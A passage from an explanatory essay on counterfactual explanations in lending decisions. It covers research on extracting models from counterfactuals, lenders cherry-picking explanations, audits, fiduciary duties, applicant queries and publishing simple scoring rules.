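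One counterfactual can be enough. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that the nearest counterfactual reveals a linear rule completely if the lender uses a smooth distance, such as one that squares the changes. With squared distances, the search changes each feature in proportion to its weight times the square of its scale. A competitor who knows the scales can reverse the calculation:

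weight is proportional to change ÷ scale²

With the first lender's median absolute deviations as scales, Ana's nearest approved file gives away the weights:

| | Change | Scale | Change ÷ scale² | Relative to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of dollars) | +7.416 | 12 | 0.0515 | 1 |
| Years in current job | +0.824 | 2 | 0.2060 | 4 |
| Debt (thousands of dollars) | −1.288 | 5 | −0.0515 | −1 |

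These are the weights of the invented rule, and scoring the changed file with them gives the threshold of 60.

A counterfactual reveals less when the distance used to choose it adds up the changes without squaring them, because it then usually changes only one feature. Otto and colleagues show that a competitor then needs one more counterfactual than there are features, which makes four for income, years and debt. If the lender builds in a safety margin of known size, the competitor also needs an ordinary decision to go with each counterfactual, which doubles the number of queries. These results assume that every feature can take any value and that the competitor can submit any file it likes. An online tool might allow such submissions, but a person who gets one letter per application can't make them.

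More complicated models take more work to copy. In 2020, Aïvodji and colleagues used 1,000 queries to train a copy that agreed with the original about 93 percent of the time on an income dataset, according to *SoK*, a review of 25 studies by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026). In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) recovered decision trees and random forests exactly. They request the counterfactual nearest to the center of the space of possible files, which reveals one of the model's cutoffs. They then divide the space at that cutoff and repeat the step in each part until no part contains both approvals and denials. For decision trees, their method needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the only earlier exact method.

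The method can still require many queries. A model with five cutoffs on each of four features could divide the space into 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 boxes, which would take up to 2,591 queries to map. Each query must also return the exact nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker specifies, which ordinary denial letters don't do.

Lenders have reason to be cautious about disclosure to protect people's privacy as well as their own secrets. Oksuz and colleagues report that the distance between a person's file and their counterfactual can help an attacker find out whether that person's record was in the training data. Someone who obtains another person's SHAP scores may be able to infer private facts about them. Withholding explanations does not fully prevent such attacks, because attackers can build their own explanations from a model's decisions alone. The review finds no type of explanation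 that is always unsafe and no defense that always works. It therefore gives lenders good reason to limit queries, but little reason to refuse Ana a single counterfactual.

### Disclosing how the lender chooses

Barocas and colleagues say that lenders should, at a minimum, disclose how they generate explanations, and that the law should require it. For Ben's letter, an auditor would ask for the comparison group or distance measure, the features the search could not change, the model version, any random settings, and the rule for breaking ties. All of these should be dated before the denial. The auditor would then run the method on Ben's file. If the results included the bankruptcy but the letter listed only income, the lender would have failed the audit.

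A lender can also pass this test and still send a bad letter. Suppose its stated method is to change as few features as possible. Removing the bankruptcy, earning $36,000 more and staying nine more years in the job each change one feature, so the lender could send Ben whichever explanation it liked. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best one available by the lender's real criterion, with ties broken by a fixed rule. They warn that a lender can look at the possible explanations first, then announce a respectable criterion that favors the one it wants.

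Researchers tested how easily an auditor would notice that counterfactuals had been chosen selectively. They generated counterfactuals from a random forest while secretly avoiding any that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. When they claimed to have chosen the nearest counterfactual, the auditor could see from ten cases that this was false. When they instead claimed to have chosen the one with the fewest changes, the first ten cases showed no sign of deception, but a check of 100 cases exposed it in eight. If 8 percent of a lender's letters revealed such a deception, a random sample of ten would miss them all 43 percent of the time, and an auditor would need to sample 36 letters for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

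Chance can also hide the selection. The software's search is partly random, so Hinns and colleagues ran it many times, with and without the secret restriction. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted search changed fewer features on average. By the stated criterion, the manipulated explanations then looked better than the honest ones. An auditor who had only the letters would have almost no chance of detecting the selection, and applicants or journalists who pooled letters would face the same problem. Hinns and colleagues conclude that standard, reproducible procedures are more promising than trying to detect manipulation afterward.

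Disclosure is still useful because outsiders can criticize a method they can read. Researchers at Wells Fargo published the bank's proposed method for choosing reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues could therefore question its worked example, which compares applicants with a favorable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. A plain-language version of the method would fit naturally on explanation cards, which Günther and colleagues designed so that the provider has to state what a person can and cannot conclude.

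### A duty of loyalty

Barocas and colleagues also propose exploring fiduciary duties, which require someone in a position of trust to act in another person's best interests. They think the case for these duties is especially good here because it may be impossible to explain a model well enough for applicants to plan for themselves, and because the lender may gain by steering applicants toward a particular plan.

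An auditor enforcing such a duty would ask which explanations the lender considered, what it expected to earn from each, and how it used anything the applicant told it in confidence. The lender would fail the audit if it hid Ana's 9 percent option because it would earn more from the other. It would also fail if Ben, hoping for better advice, mentioned the illness that caused his bankruptcy and the lender then counted the illness against him.

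A duty of loyalty to applicants could conflict with the loyalty a lender's managers already owe the company. A loyal adviser might tell Ben to borrow from a competitor that ignores old bankruptcies, and no lender would welcome a duty to say so. Legal scholars also disagree about whether fiduciary duties are a good way to regulate companies that hold personal data. A narrower duty seems more workable. The lender could still refuse the loan, but it could not choose explanations for profit or use private facts for anything except advice. This would resolve much of the autonomy paradox, because Ana could tell the lender about her parent without fear. However, the duty would be hard to enforce unless the lender kept records of the options it rejected.

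### Letting outsiders query the model

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), Huang and Grote consider applicants who want to contest a decision rather than follow advice. These applicants suspect an error that the lender may prefer to hide, so the two sides are adversaries, and the lender should not be the one to choose the counterfactual. Huang and Grote propose letting applicants test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own.

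Ben could first ask whether he would have got the loan without the bankruptcy, and learn that he would have. He could then enter the best file he could have within a year, and learn that the lender would still deny him. He would learn more from these two queries than from the $36,000 sentence. The queries would also reveal little about the lender's rule, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules, while a single nearest counterfactual can reveal a linear rule exactly. Applicants who pooled their queries would learn more.

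A few queries may not be enough to find discrimination. Huang and Grote describe a model that would have given an applicant an interview if she had been a white man, but not if only her race or only her gender had been different. To rule out such cases, someone has to test every combination of changes, which means 7 tests for three yes-or-no features and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote also argue that an applicant should be able to demand a review if changing race alone would have reversed a denial, even if race was not the main reason for it and a smaller change would also have reversed it.

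An independent auditor who is bound to secrecy can run thousands of queries without exposing the model to competitors. To check Ben's letter, the auditor would ask for the model the lender used on the day of the denial, then change one feature at a time and then several together. If removing the bankruptcy alone led to approval, a letter that didn't mention the bankruptcy would fail, even if what it said about income was true. The auditor should also rerun past applications and compare the results with the decisions people received, in case the lender has supplied a different model. Even then, queries that change only race won't reveal that a model uses ZIP codes as a substitute for race.

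The auditor also has to choose a test of whether the reasons match the model, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a lender automatically denies anyone with a bankruptcy or a recent default, Ben has both, and his letter names only the bankruptcy. One test changes the named feature to a favorable value. Ben is still denied because of the default, so the bankruptcy seems not to matter. Another test keeps the named feature and makes everything else favorable. Ben is still denied, so the bankruptcy seems to explain everything. The auditor should say in advance which test fits the purpose of the letter, or could be accused of cherry-picking too.

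### Publishing a simple model

A lender that used a short scoring rule could publish all of it. Ben could then see the 40 points he lost, work out what he would need, and decide what was possible without telling anyone about his health. The lender could not choose which reasons to disclose, and competitors would have nothing left to extract. An auditor would apply the rule to Ben's file and check that the score is 24. If it wasn't, the lender would have misapplied the rule or published a flattering one while using a different model to make decisions.

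If the lender disclosed every weight, it would lose a trade secret, and applicants could game the rule more easily. The loss of secrecy matters less for linear models, which remain common in banking, because a few counterfactuals can reveal them anyway. Gaming is the more serious problem. The lender could rely less on features that people can fake, but its predictions might then be less accurate.

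Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a bad rule, as the Pennsylvania sentencing tool showed. Most applicants would still want a short letter, and the lender would still choose what went into it, but anyone could check that choice against the published rule. If the model had hundreds of decision trees, publication would give Ben thousands of branches and no practical way to find the ones that decided his case. He would do better with a few queries of his own and an auditor whom the lender didn't choose.
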